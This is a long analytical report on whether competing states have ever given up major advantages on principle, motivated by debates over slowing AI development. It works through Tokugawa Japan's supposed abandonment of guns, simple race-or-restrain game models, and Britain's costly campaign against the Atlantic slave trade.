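# Have states in competition ever given up major advantages on principle?

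## What would count as a state giving up a major advantage on principle?

Political scientists and historians have argued for decades over whether states ever act on moral grounds at a serious loss to themselves, and they keep returning to the same few cases. Britain campaigned against the Atlantic slave trade for sixty years. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and several countries that had such weapons, or could have built them, chose to go without. In each case, a government seems to have given up something useful while competing with other states. It is harder to establish that the government did so because it thought the thing was wrong, since governments have many reasons for such decisions and tend to publicize the most admirable one.

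States are in strategic competition when each one's security or standing depends on its strength relative to the others. A state shows principled restraint when it declines an available advantage because it thinks taking it would be wrong, however useful it would be. This report asks how often, if ever, states in strategic competition show such restraint.

The question matters to the debate over artificial intelligence, where people often dismiss proposals to slow down with some version of "if we don't, they will". In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas describes the reasoning behind that reply. Military and economic competition gives every developer a strong reason to continue despite some risk, and anyone who holds back merely leaves the technology to less scrupulous developers. The strongest version of this argument assumes that no state ever gives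 up a major advantage on principle, and one clear counterexample would prove that assumption false. But it wouldn't show a government what a particular rival will do next year, so the conditions under which states have held back matter as much as whether they have.

### A definition and five tests

The most careful definition available comes from Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, a 1999 study of the British campaign against the slave trade. They define a costly moral action as a policy that a state explicitly justifies on moral grounds and that, on balance, harms the material interests of its own citizens: their wealth, lives or national security. Many or most citizens must also recognise that the policy does this harm, even if they have only a vague idea of how much, so a loss that a government blunders into does not count.

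Kaufmann and Pape also require that most of the country's important political groups, and above all the policy's keenest supporters, bear some of the net loss. They call it a hijacking of the state if a small group shifts the whole loss onto everyone else or makes money from the policy. Supporters may still gain political influence, because the winners of a policy contest usually do, and a definition that ruled this out would rule out every case.

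The definition needs some additions to fit the question about competition. It works best for actions whose expenses historians can add up, such as sending out a naval squadron. When a state holds back instead, there are no expenses to add up, because it gives up the value of something it never had. The definition also doesn't require a rival. The five tests below keep its core requirements of a real sacrifice and a moral reason, and add what is missing. Several of the examples that fail the tests come from the list of delayed and abandoned technologies in Maas's Verfassungsblog essay.

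1. Was the thing forgone valuable? The physicist Edward Teller proposed a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and it never left the drawing board. It is hard to think of a target that needed it, so the United States lost little by going without.
2. Was it really available? Project Excalibur was an American plan for a laser in space that would shoot down missiles. Maas counts it among the projects that the United States dropped over risks and treaty commitments. But nobody ever showed that the laser would work as a weapon, and a state cannot give up what it cannot have.
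3. Was there a rival who could gain? Norway gave an average of 1 percent of its national product in development aid between 1975 and 1996, about four-fifths of it with no requirement to buy Norwegian goods. That is a real moral cost by Kaufmann and Pape's definition, but no competitor of Norway's grew stronger at its expense.
4. Did principle make the difference? Maas puts delays in India's nuclear weapons programme down to political or bureaucratic infighting. Officials who block each other's projects may produce something that looks like abstinence from a distance.
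5. Did the restraint last? In the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928 governments renounced war as an instrument of national policy. Italy had joined the pact, and invaded Ethiopia seven years later.

All five are matters of degree, and the last has no natural cut-off. A reasonable minimum is that the restraint outlasts the government that began it and holds at least once when breaking it would have benefited the state.

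AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, independently arrived at a similar list. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which an actor could have expected substantial value from a technology but left it alone because of downsides that would not directly affect that actor. This covers value, availability and motive, but leaves out the rival, which the "if we don't, they will" argument depends on.

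### What restraint is easy to confuse with

Arms control is the most common source of confusion about whether a state has given up an advantage on principle. When two states each cut their missiles on condition that the other does too, each gets the other's restraint in return for its own. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, a 1978 article on why states that want peace still arm against each other, Jervis compares this position to Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters eat well if they all stay at their posts, but a hunter who stays while the others wander off goes hungry. Staying takes trust, and perhaps courage, but not a willingness to lose. Reciprocal restraint may still have moral origins, since people often campaign for treaties because they think a weapon is abominable. But if the other side cheats, a state that was only trading will stop restraining itself, while a state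 acting on principle has at least some reason to continue. Unilateral renunciation, where a state gives something up without requiring its rivals to follow, is therefore much better evidence of principle.

Retiring a weapon that the generals no longer want doesn't count as giving up a major advantage. Such cases are harder to detect, because the government has good reason to present the decision as a moral one and nobody at home has much reason to contradict it. The useful evidence is in private documents where military staffs estimated the weapon's value before anyone decided to retire it.

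A state that gives up an advantage out of fear for its own safety is not acting on principle. If a country refuses to breed a dangerous microbe because it might leak into its own cities, it is being prudent, and a selfish state would do the same. AI Impacts handles this well by counting only harms that fall on others or risks "the decisionmaker does not believe in". Much of the case for slowing down AI concerns dangers to everyone, including those building it, so a government that slowed down for that reason would not be showing principled restraint. It would need good judgment about risk, which states may have shown more or less often than self-denial.

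### Mixed motives and missing records

Kaufmann and Pape accept that many or most moral actions abroad form part of policies that also serve the state's wealth or power, and that the moral element is sometimes a side effect or a cover story. Their examples are stricter than their wording, which requires only harm *on balance*, so a policy could serve some security interest and still qualify if it did the state more harm than good. They exclude the American liberation of occupied countries in the Second World War because the United States was also protecting itself, and they note that observers disagree about Kosovo.

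A more workable approach is to ask whether the state would have made the same decision without the moral reason. But suppose a cabinet is evenly split over whether a weapon is worth the money, and moral disgust leads one minister to switch sides and reject it. Principle made the difference, yet the state gave up very little, since half the cabinet already thought the weapon was a poor buy. A case can therefore pass the fourth test easily because it barely passes the first. The most useful cases are those in which officials agreed that what they were giving up was valuable and gave it up anyway.

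The historical record makes such cases harder to recognize. As Maas points out in the Verfassungsblog essay, people remember dangerous new weapons and failed treaties, while weapons that were proposed but never built end up in footnotes, if they left any papers at all. When a state did abandon something promising, later readers tend to conclude that it could never have worked and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it. Maas thinks these habits make people too pessimistic, and that the record of restraint, though imperfect, is better than one would expect from rational self-interest.

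Historians know about what survives. *No True Scotland*, by criticalmaas, gives an example from Benjamin Breen. In the second century, the Kushan rulers built wooden towers at what is now Peshawar that rose 400 to 700 feet, higher than almost anything in Rome. Hardly anyone has heard of them because lightning burned them to the ground.

But missing records are not evidence of restraint, and a search for hidden cases will also turn up false ones. Weavers worked for five thousand years without the flying shuttle, until 1733. According to Maas, nobody had noticed the opportunity, so the delay was not self-denial. His list also includes a 250-year ban on firearms in Japan, which is probably the most famous example of a society giving up a weapon, but it is a weak example.

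### Tokugawa Japan and the gun

The story comes mainly from *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College. Perrin argued that the Japanese took up firearms in the sixteenth century, then stopped using them for more than two hundred years after 1637 and went back to the sword. In a passage that the Nippon Foundation reproduces, he offers the Japanese experiment as encouragement to people trying to control nuclear weapons. Many writers on gun control and arms control still repeat the story.

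Historians of Japan mostly reject Perrin's claim that the country gave up guns. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, collects their findings, including counts that are hard to reconcile with a country without guns. A lord in Kumamoto surveyed parts of his domain and found that villagers held 1,630 firearms in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers held more than 1,000, while the warrior class held 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households owned 436 guns in 1745, and 586 by 1836. After the rebellion of 1637–38, which Perrin treats as the start of the gunless age, one lord confiscated 324 firearms from the surviving rebels, but his successor returned them in 1639.

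The laws were meant to control who carried swords, because swords marked a man as a warrior. Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who unified the country, ordered villagers in 1588 to surrender weapons of every kind, including guns, but his officials made no concerted effort to take the guns. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, kept to the same policy. Villagers used their guns to hunt boar and deer. Enomoto also describes an informal understanding that lords and villagers would not shoot at each other, which is an example of reciprocal restraint within one country. According to Enomoto, the lords kept to it largely because they would have lost their legitimacy by breaking it.

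Perrin has some defenders. The blogger lupusyonderboy (2021), in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, quotes Alexander Astroth's view that Japan stopped making and improving guns in the seventeenth century because the shogunate deliberately ended the work, not because peace had made guns irrelevant. Astroth may well be right. Counts of hunting guns do not refute him, since a country can keep its old muskets while losing the skill to make better ones.

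Even if the shogunate did choose to halt military innovation, the case still fails. *a giant step back* (1979), Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's review from the year the book came out, questioned whether an episode in a closed, feudal country during a long peace could establish much about controlling technology. No foreign power stood ready to take advantage of Japan's old-fashioned muskets. The shogunate's only immediate rivals were the regional lords, and a ruler who keeps better guns away from potential challengers is securing an advantage. The restraint lasted long enough to pass the fifth test, but it lasted because it failed the third. When Western warships arrived in the 1850s, the Japanese began buying and making modern guns almost at once.

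### Why competition should defeat restraint

Cases without a rival prove little because there are strong arguments that having a rival greatly changes how a state behaves. One comes from realism, the school of international relations that Kenneth Waltz and John Mearsheimer did most to shape in recent decades. Realists argue that because no higher authority protects states or enforces their agreements, each must look after its own survival. Since none can be sure what the others intend, each must also watch its strength relative to theirs. Jervis argues that policies that would benefit everyone if all states cooperated may be disastrous for a state whose partners do not, and that knowing this pushes states into behaviour that leaves all of them worse off.

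Kaufmann and Pape conclude from this that a realist state should never pursue a moral goal to the point of offending any serious military power whose choice of allies might matter in a future war. It should also refuse any adverse shift in relative wealth, because wealth pays for armies. Relative gains, meaning changes in a state's position compared with its rivals, take priority over absolute gains. These rules permit a costly moral policy only if every important military power joins in and all share the cost equally. Three great powers acting together would not be enough, because those that stayed out would gain on all three.

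Realism depends on leaders reasoning in this way, and a sceptic can reply that some leaders are pious or stubborn, or answer to voters who are. The selection argument avoids this objection because it doesn't depend on what leaders want. States that turn down useful weapons and profitable industries will, on average, grow weaker than states that accept them. The weaker states lose territory, influence or independence, or copy their rivals out of fear. After enough time, the states that remain are the ones that don't abstain. Allan Dafoe named this mechanism military-economic adaptationism in a 2015 paper on technological determinism, the view that technology follows a path that societies do little to steer. In his version, officials in a single ministry have real options over ten years, but across many states and over centuries, military and economic competition narrows those options.

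The selection argument would also explain why clear cases of restraint are scarce. But scarcity alone does not confirm it, because the record would look much the same whether some states abstained and did not survive or no state ever abstained.

### Replies from survival and from norms

Selection works only if abstaining weakens states and weakness leads to their removal. According to *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), by the political scientist Tanisha Fazal, a state vanished from the map every three years on average between 1816 and 1945, about forty in all, and roughly a quarter of the states of that period died violently at some point. Since 1945 this has hardly happened. People sometimes cite her work for the claim that states rarely die, which is true only of the later period.

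Even for the earlier period, though, Fazal's findings do not fit the selection argument neatly. In *State Death in the International System* (2004), she reports that buffer states, those caught between two rivals, were the most likely to die, and that the link between a state's power and its survival was tenuous. Austria, Prussia and Russia carved up Poland between 1772 and 1795 in large part because it lay between them. If many states died because of where they were, competition did not reliably select for fit policies. About half the states that died violently after 1816 also came back later.

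This reply does not fully answer the argument. A state can survive for centuries and still stop being a great power, and the governments of great powers clearly care about that. Competition once threatened states' survival, but since 1945 it may be fairer to say that it threatens their standing. That leaves many states with a wide security margin, which is how far a state can fall behind, or how much extra it can spend, without endangering its survival. A state with a wide margin can give up an advantage on principle and still survive, but it will not necessarily choose to.

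Fazal credits much of the change to a norm against conquest, which may itself be a case of restraint on a large scale. She gives several reasons why states keep the norm. Some have no territorial ambitions; Woodrow Wilson championed the integrity of borders once the United States had finished its own expansion and no longer clearly wanted more land. Others value stability or fear punishment. Only states that have absorbed the norm so deeply that breaking it has become inconceivable are acting on principle. Outsiders can't tell these states apart until one has both a motive and an opportunity for conquest, as Russia did in 2022. It is also unclear how much the norm explains. Fazal herself mentions nuclear weapons and the falling profits of conquest in an age of trade, and PRIO, the peace research institute in Oslo, reports that a newer study by Lemke finds that the post-1945 norm seems to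 have lowered death rates more among unrecognised territories and rebel governments than among sovereign states.

The other general reply concerns what states want. Realists treat states' interests as more or less given, while constructivists such as Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink hold that people shape those interests through argument. They define a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". Finnemore and Sikkink's 1998 article *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* describes a life cycle in which a few committed people promote a norm, a cascade of states adopts it, and states finally internalise it and stop debating it. On this view, a government may forgo an advantage because using it would conflict with the kind of country it believes itself to be.

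That seems right as far as it goes, but it makes sacrifice harder to document. Once a norm is a taboo, a prohibition so strong that leaders rule the act out without weighing its benefits, nobody writes down what they are giving up. Sacrifice is easiest to see early on, while people are still arguing about how much they would lose. More damagingly, Kaufmann and Pape point out that most constructivist case studies concern moral efforts that required little sacrifice, and what persuades a state to make a small gesture may not persuade it to accept a large loss. Their own explanation of the British case relies more on domestic politics, and on a religious minority that at several moments held the balance between the parties.

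### A game with two states

A small game helps show how these arguments differ. Two states each decide whether to race for an advantage or restrain themselves, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers are material payoffs to the state choosing the row, and higher is better.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 1 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

If its rival shows restraint, a state gets 4 points for racing and 3 for restraint. If its rival races, it gets 2 for racing and 1 for restraint. Racing is better by one point either way, so both states race and get 2 each, although they would each have gotten 3 if both had shown restraint. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and it is how realists see competition between states.

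Suppose the payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 2.5. If the rival restrains with probability *p*, restraint is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, and racing is worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 0.5*p*. Restraint is better when *p* is above 2/3. The game is now a stag hunt, in which the better choice depends on how confident each side is that the other will restrain. The lower payoff represents anything that makes a lead worth less, such as a rival that can catch up within months, a new weapon that adds little to the old ones, or other countries punishing whoever uses it. Verification, which lets one state check that another is keeping its word, helps by raising *p*. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, likewise stresses the ability to tell cooperation from cheating.

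If the 2.5 stays and the payoff for restraining alone also rises from 1 to 2.2, restraint wins whether the rival restrains (3 against 2.5) or races (2.2 against 2), so the state no longer needs to trust its rival. The higher payoff represents a wide security margin, which could come from a surrounding ocean, dependable allies, or other weapons that deter attack. Jervis makes the same two points in general terms, arguing that cooperation is more likely when states have little to gain from exploiting others and little to lose from being exploited, and that both conditions tend to hold where defence is easier than attack.

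Both changes are necessary. If the payoff for restraining alone is 2.2 but the payoff for racing alone stays at 4, restraint is the better choice only when *p* is below 1/6, which means the rival is very likely to race. A safe state facing a restrained rival would still race to win the prize.

None of this involves principle yet, because the payoffs are material. A state that restrains itself in the last version, with 2.5 and 2.2, gives up nothing, and one that does so in the stag hunt because it trusts its rival is practising reciprocal restraint. Principled restraint would mean holding back in the original game, where doing so lowers the state's payoff by one point whatever the rival does. If a government, or the voters it depends on, has a moral objection to racing, we can represent its strength as *m* and subtract that from both numbers in the bottom row. Restraint then has the higher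 payoff in both columns once *m* exceeds 1. Norms, on the constructivist account, work by changing *m*.

Repeating the original game can also sustain restraint. Suppose each state holds back until the other races, then races in every later round. A state that races first gains one point in that round but loses one in every round after it. It has no net gain from racing first if it values each round at least half as much as the one before.

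Both of these escapes weaken when the prize is a decisive advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. As a rough illustration, suppose a state that races alone gets 10 and a state that restrains itself alone gets −5. Racing is now better by seven points whatever the other state does, so deducting 2 points for moral objections to racing, which was more than enough before, no longer changes the choice. The threat of retaliation also weakens, because a state that has won such a lead may be able to prevent a next round.

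## Did Britain sacrifice its own interests to end the slave trade?

Kaufmann and Pape think only Britain's campaign against the slave trade clearly meets their definition of a costly moral action. Britain banned its own slave trade in 1807, when it dominated the business, and over the next sixty years it pressed other countries to give up theirs. Kaufmann and Pape also consider the campaign the most expensive moral effort any modern state has made abroad. If Britain acted from self-interest, the claim that states never give up a major advantage on principle becomes much harder to challenge.

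Britain had a lot to lose. British ships carried 52 percent of the slaves transported across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies grew 55 percent of the world's sugar in 1805–06. Both shares were rising. Anti-Slavery International (2017) gives a lower figure for the slave trade, about 40 percent of European trading on the African coast at the end of the eighteenth century. But according to Royal Museums Greenwich, about 1,340 British voyages carried nearly 400,000 Africans between 1791 and 1800. That is roughly half of the 771,000 people who arrived in the Americas in the 1790s by Kaufmann and Pape's count, so 52 percent looks about right.

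Ending the slave trade also threatened Britain's sugar business. West Indian sugar was worth about 4 percent of Britain's national income, and trade with the islands reached 21 percent of its overseas trade in 1803–07. The plantations needed a constant supply of new slaves because more people died on them than were born. The Mesopotamia estate in Jamaica, for example, bought 160 slaves between 1762 and 1789 but ended the period with only 31 more than it started with (Daunton 2023).

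### From abolition to coercion

In 1806 Parliament banned the slave trade to colonies that Britain had recently captured from its enemies. In 1807 it banned all slave imports into the British West Indies, prohibited British subjects from taking part in the trade anywhere, and closed British ports to foreign slavers. Neither act freed anyone, and enforcement was weak at first. *Those who wish to see the Slave System decline* (2025), a history of abolitionism at Cambridge University, describes the early measures as a "paper tiger" because smuggling continued. In 1811 Parliament made slave trading punishable by fourteen years in a penal colony, and in 1824 it declared the trade piracy.

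The abolitionists had wrongly expected that planters would treat their slaves better once they could no longer buy replacements, and that other countries would follow Britain's example. In 1823 they began a second campaign, this time for emancipation, and ten years later Parliament passed an act to free the slaves in most of the empire. Historic England's *1834* lists the exceptions as Ceylon, St Helena and the territories of the East India Company.

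The 1833 act gave £20 million to the slave owners and nothing to the slaves. It also required the slaves to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" for several years. AAIHS's *British Culpability in the Trading and Enslavement of Africans* reports that the owners valued their slaves at about £47 million in total, and argues that apprenticeship was meant to cover the other £27 million through unpaid labour. By that estimate, Parliament planned for the slaves to contribute more in labour than British taxpayers did in money. A new wave of petitions forced Parliament to end the scheme early, in 1838.

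Other countries' slave ships were a harder problem. Nearly every Atlantic state agreed in principle to stop trading, but a slaver could escape the Royal Navy by flying the flag of a country that didn't allow the British to search its ships. Britain spent decades negotiating for the right to search these ships. From about 1835 it also relied more on force, increasing its patrol off West Africa from fewer than ten ships to about fifteen, and then to about thirty from 1844. In 1839 Parliament authorised the navy to search Portuguese ships without Portugal's consent, and three years later Portugal signed a treaty that satisfied Britain. Parliament authorised similar searches of Brazilian ships in 1845. In June 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours, burned slave ships and sent men ashore, and Brazil gave in that September. Cuba, the last large market, banned further imports in 1867.

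The economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan recently assembled new archival data on the naval campaign in their paper *The long campaign*. According to Marginal Revolution's summary of their findings, *The British War on Slavery* (2025), the patrols took up over 14 percent of the Royal Navy's fleet at their peak, in the late 1840s and early 1850s. The navy captured about 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people. The Conversation's *Royal Navy sailors were appalled by conditions on slave ships* gives a higher figure of nearly 200,000, out of an estimated 3.2 million taken from West Africa between 1808 and 1863. So the patrols rescued at most about one captive in sixteen. Gwee and Tan credit Brazil's decision to close its market in 1850 with a much larger effect, although British pressure contributed to that decision.

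### What the campaign cost

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the campaign cost Britain an average of 1.78 percent of its national income every year from 1808 to 1867. They break the loss down like this:

| What Britain lost or paid | Average yearly cost (% of national income) |
|---|---|
| Its own slave trade, and sales of goods to slavers | 0.55 |
| Exports to its West Indian colonies | 0.54 |
| Extra money that consumers paid for sugar | 0.24 |
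| Business from shipping sugar | 0.23 |
| Exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Payment to slave owners at emancipation | 0.09 |
| Customs revenue | 0.08 |
| The navy, diplomacy and courts | 0.05 |
| Total as stated | 1.78 |

These lines add up to 1.95, which is 0.17 more than the stated total, and 0.17 is the figure for reduced exports to West Africa. The total may leave that line out because some of those exports were goods for buying slaves, which the slave-trade line already covers, or the addition may be wrong. Either way, the estimate is a little under 2 percent a year.

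Very little of this was government spending. The navy, the diplomats and the special courts together cost 0.05 percent, and the payment to slave owners cost 0.09 percent. Lost trade and higher sugar prices made up 1.73 of the 1.95 percent, or nearly nine-tenths.

That makes the total much less certain than it looks. A historian can look up what the navy spent, but has to estimate what British merchants would have earned if the slave trade had continued. A speaker in a History Reclaimed webinar points out that most British shipowners in 1807 could find legitimate and fairly profitable work in a booming Atlantic economy. Their loss was the difference between what they earned and what they would have earned as slavers, which may be much smaller than the full value of the trade. Even if the true cost were only half of Kaufmann and Pape's figure, it would still be about four times the 0.23 percent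 of national product that rich countries gave in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996.

Popular accounts tend to exaggerate the cost of the naval campaign. The Conversation repeats an estimate that the operations off West Africa took half of all naval spending at their peak, which it puts at between 1 and 2 percent of government expenditure. If both were true, the entire Royal Navy would have cost only 2 to 4 percent of the budget, which is hard to believe of the world's strongest fleet. Half of naval spending also seems too much for 14 percent of the navy's ships. The historian Alan Lester quotes another claim, that the navy's operations cost more than Britain had earlier earned from slaving. That is also hard to believe, because Kaufmann and Pape's table puts the whole suppression effort at about an eleventh of what Britain lost each year by leaving the slave trade. Sullivan, in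 *Britain's War Against the Slave Trade*, estimates that the squadron cost almost £40 million over its sixty years. In Kaufmann and Pape's table, the £20 million for slave owners comes to 0.09 percent a year, so £40 million would be roughly 0.18 percent. That is more than they allow for the navy, but still much less than the loss from leaving the trade.

About 5,000 Britons also died in the campaign, mostly from disease. Sullivan's figure of about 2,000 covers only seamen, while Kaufmann and Pape include soldiers, officials and members of inland expeditions.

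Because this report is about competition, Britain's losses relative to its rivals matter most. In the 35 years after 1807, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly 25 percent, while production in competing slave economies rose by more than 210 percent. Britain's share of the world's sugar fell from 55 percent in 1805 to 15 percent by 1850. American, French and Spanish traders took over the African markets that British merchants had left.

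The campaign also harmed Britain's security. French anger at British searches forced Britain to suspend its search agreement with France in 1845, when relations were already poor. Kaufmann and Pape argue that this helped push Britain into an alliance with Russia, which encouraged the Tsar to take the risks that led to the Crimean War. The last part of their argument is speculative, since Britain and France had already quarrelled over Egypt in 1840. But Britain plainly did annoy powerful states for the sake of the campaign.

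The public knew that it was paying. In 1789, 769 Sheffield cutlers petitioned against the slave trade, though they said they expected to lose exports to Africa if it ended. In 1833 Parliament expected the payment to slave owners to require a 4 percent rise in all taxes for ten years. From 1835 to 1846, import duties that protected British colonial sugar from cheaper slave-grown sugar cost consumers at least £5 million a year. The total was at least £55 million, nearly three times what the slave owners received. Abolitionists usually played down the costs of each new step, but their opponents publicised them energetically.

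### How a minority got its way

By the middle of the eighteenth century most Britons thought slavery was immoral, but they did nothing about it. Kaufmann and Pape credit the Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists, and evangelicals inside the Church with changing this. Many of them believed that God punished whole nations for their sins. They saw the loss of the American colonies in 1783 as a sign of his anger, and in 1807 the abolitionist James Stephen blamed the slave trade for the calamities of the war with France.

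Dissenters also had grievances at home. The law barred them from the universities and some public offices, and made them pay tithes to a Church that owned two slave plantations in Barbados. In the West Indies, planters harassed their missionaries and killed some, and the colonial clergy tolerated this. The abolitionists came to see the planters, the aristocracy and the Church as parts of one corrupt system, and wanted to reform all of it. Kaufmann and Pape think this explains why the abolitionists accepted such high costs, since people who think their country is rotten care more about changing it than about its wealth. Some conservatives disliked slavery but opposed abolition because they thought their country was just and wanted to keep it strong.

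The abolitionists' fear of God's punishment raises a problem for the fourth test, because fear for one's own safety is prudence. But their fear depended on a moral judgment, since anyone who saw nothing wrong with the slave trade had no reason to expect God to punish Britain for it. It seems fair to count their motive as principle, although they did think Britain would get something in return.

The abolitionists were never numerous enough to win alone. In 1807 the three largest Dissenting sects made up about 3.5 percent of adults, and about thirty members of the House of Commons, whom other politicians called the "Saints", were firmly committed to abolition. The slave owners also had few reliable supporters, between twenty and thirty-six. Most members of Parliament were Tories, the conservative party that governed for nearly all of this period, or Whigs, their more reform-minded rivals.

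Kaufmann and Pape call the resulting bargain a "saintly logroll". In an ordinary logroll, two groups vote for each other's favourite projects. The Saints had no votes to trade, because they disagreed among themselves about almost everything except slavery, but they could offer respectability. About 390,000 people had signed petitions against the slave trade in 1791–92, nearly a fifth of all adult men and more people than had elected Parliament. After years of war and political repression, both parties wanted to look responsive to the public. Abolition was an easier concession than giving more people the vote, because most of its effects would be overseas. The historian Robin Blackburn makes a similar argument in Workers' Liberty's *Robin Blackburn on the dynamics of anti-slavery* (2017). Britain's rulers were "a hard-hearted lot", he says, but they needed the public behind them in a long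 war.

The Dissenters became much more powerful after the Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to many middle-class men. They now made up about 21 percent of voters, and the gap between the two main parties in national elections from 1835 to 1857 was between 4 and 16 percent, so either party could lose power by offending them. The Whigs lost power this way in 1841, after they proposed to lower the duties on foreign sugar, most of it slave-grown. Thirty-three of their own members deserted them over the proposal, and the government fell.

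Gwee and Tan give more weight to conviction. They examined the votes in Parliament on whether to end the patrols and found, according to Marginal Revolution, that ideology was the dominant factor in support for keeping them. The blogger agrees, though he says he usually looks for self-interest behind political decisions. Conviction and electoral self-interest can be hard to tell apart. A member who opposed slavery on principle and a member who feared his Dissenting voters would often vote the same way, and voters who opposed slavery would tend to elect members who did too. National pride also played some part. In 1850, when Parliament rejected a motion to withdraw the squadron, some members argued that Britain would lose prestige if it gave up.

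Both explanations leave out the slaves. Bennett and Dawkins (2023) argue that British commemorations have neglected the people who fought for their own freedom and brought abolition closer. Their point applies best to emancipation. In response to a revolt in Jamaica in 1831, planter-led militias killed hundreds of black people and burned churches, which disgusted much of the British public. The following year, the abolitionists' leader in Parliament warned of civil war in the colonies if slavery continued. Some who voted for emancipation in 1833 may therefore have been trying to prevent a war, so emancipation is weaker evidence of principle than the act of 1807.

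### What the war with France changed

Rivalry with France delayed abolition for more than a decade. The House of Commons passed bills against the slave trade in 1792 and 1793, but the House of Lords shelved them. After war with France began in 1793, the Commons narrowly rejected six more bills between 1795 and 1805. Kaufmann and Pape attribute this mainly to fear of revolution at home. British republicans supported abolition and the French revolutionaries had abolished slavery, so many conservatives concluded that the cause was dangerous.

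The historian Christer Petley describes how defenders of the slave trade also appealed to national security, arguing that the trade and the colonies helped to sustain the navy. Many naval officers who had served in the Caribbean sympathised with them. In a letter to Simon Taylor, a wealthy sugar planter, Admiral Nelson called the abolitionist William Wilberforce "cursed" and "hypocritical". These objections were sincere and came from people responsible for winning the war. They closely resemble the "if we don't, they will" argument.

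In October 1805 Nelson's fleet destroyed French and Spanish naval power at Trafalgar, and within eighteen months Parliament had abolished the slave trade. By then the war had cleared the Atlantic of almost all ships that were not British or working in Britain's interests, according to the History Reclaimed webinar. For the moment, few competitors could take over the trade Britain was giving up. Britain was also safer from invasion than it had been for years.

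The 1806 act even looked like a war measure. Britain expected to return the captured French colonies when peace came, and ministers argued that it would be foolish to supply them with slaves in the meantime. Kaufmann and Pape call this argument "a thin pretense that fooled no one". When an opponent in the Lords accused the prime minister, Lord Grenville, of disguising abolition as national interest, he replied that he would be glad if this were true. But the argument was reasonable, and it gave hesitant members a respectable reason to vote in favour. The 1806 act is therefore poor evidence of principle. The 1807 act is much better evidence because it restricted Britain's own colonies.

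The end of the war provides even better evidence. After 1814, French, Spanish and Portuguese ships returned to the slave trade, so Britain's ban now risked giving its rivals the advantage that realists would predict. In 1814, abolitionists collected a record 750,000 signatures demanding that the government seek universal abolition at the peace negotiations in Vienna. The government tried but achieved very little. Britain still kept its ban, although Parliament could have reopened the trade.

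### Strong rivals and cheap sugar

Britain treated weak countries and strong ones very differently. It searched Portuguese ships by force and attacked Brazilian harbours. In 1841 it claimed a right to check whether ships flying the American flag were really American, but backed down when the United States objected. In 1858 it began searching for slavers in Cuban waters, then withdrew because it feared that an angry United States might seize Cuba. The United States did not agree to mutual searches until 1862, during its civil war.

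Kaufmann and Pape conclude that international constraints had only a very slight effect on British policy, but this seems to understate the effect. Slavers often flew the American flag because the British could not interfere with ships under it, so respecting that flag left a large gap in the campaign for decades.

But these retreats concerned Britain's efforts to stop other people's slave trading, and Britain never resumed its own. A state needs power over its rivals to make them hold back, but it can hold back itself without their permission, so the threat of a strong opponent limited only Britain's coercion of others.

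The sugar duties are more damaging to the case. Five years after the Whigs fell over them, Parliament agreed to tax foreign and colonial sugar equally, which opened the British market to cheap slave-grown sugar. The pressure came from consumers who wanted cheaper food, not from a foreign power, and this was the only time that a mass movement opposed the abolitionists. Sugar production in Brazil and Cuba rose sharply, and by the late 1840s slavers were taking more than 78,000 people a year from West Africa, close to the record of the 1780s. About thirty British ships were chasing slavers off the African coast while British households bought sugar from the plantations those slavers supplied.

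British policy against the slave trade wavered in 1846 for a domestic reason, although Kaufmann and Pape describe it as never wavering. For eleven years, most Britons had kept up their opposition to the trade even though it raised the price of sugar. They then gave up the part of it that made sugar more expensive but kept the patrols, which cost them much less.

### Had slavery stopped paying?

The best-known argument against the moral explanation comes from *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) by Eric Williams, a historian who later became the first prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago. The book makes two claims that people often treat as one. The first is that profits from slavery helped finance Britain's Industrial Revolution. The second is that the West Indian plantations were in decline by the time of abolition, so ending slavery served the interests of British capitalism. If the second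 claim is right, Britain gave up something that was losing its value, and the case fails the first test.

Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that Britain had ended a thriving business. Kaufmann and Pape rely on his figures and regard the decline thesis as discredited. The figures do seem decisive for 1807. World sugar production reached a new high in 1805, Britain's share was growing, and the West Indies' share of British trade peaked in the years when Parliament was debating abolition.

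Williams's argument still has some merit. The British colonies were prospering partly because of the war and partly because a slave revolt in 1791 had taken Haiti, a major competitor, out of the sugar trade. Nobody could be sure that the boom would continue in peacetime. His argument also fits emancipation better than abolition, since by 1833 the British West Indies were visibly losing ground to Cuba and Brazil. But abolition had helped cause that decline by stopping them from importing slaves.

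The historian David Brion Davis goes further, according to a review by Howard Temperley quoted on The Victorian Web. Davis thought that expanding the slave trade would probably have served Britain's interests best, because Britain could have dominated the trade and outproduced Cuba and Brazil. He broadly accepted the Victorian historian W. E. H. Lecky's description of the campaign against slavery as one of the few "perfectly virtuous acts" in the history of nations. That description is too kind, since the campaign paid the slave owners and left the slaves with nothing. But Britain could still have sacrificed major interests of its own, even though it did so little for the slaves.

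Williams's other claim, about slavery and British growth, still has support. Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson argue in *Slavery, Capitalism and the Industrial Revolution* (2023) that slavery mattered a great deal to British industrialisation. Bennett and Dawkins likewise say that research since 2007 has shown how deeply slavery was embedded in the British economy. People often use this work, with good reason, to criticise Britain's record. It also counts in Britain's favour on the first test, because Britain risked more by attacking slavery if its economy depended heavily on it.

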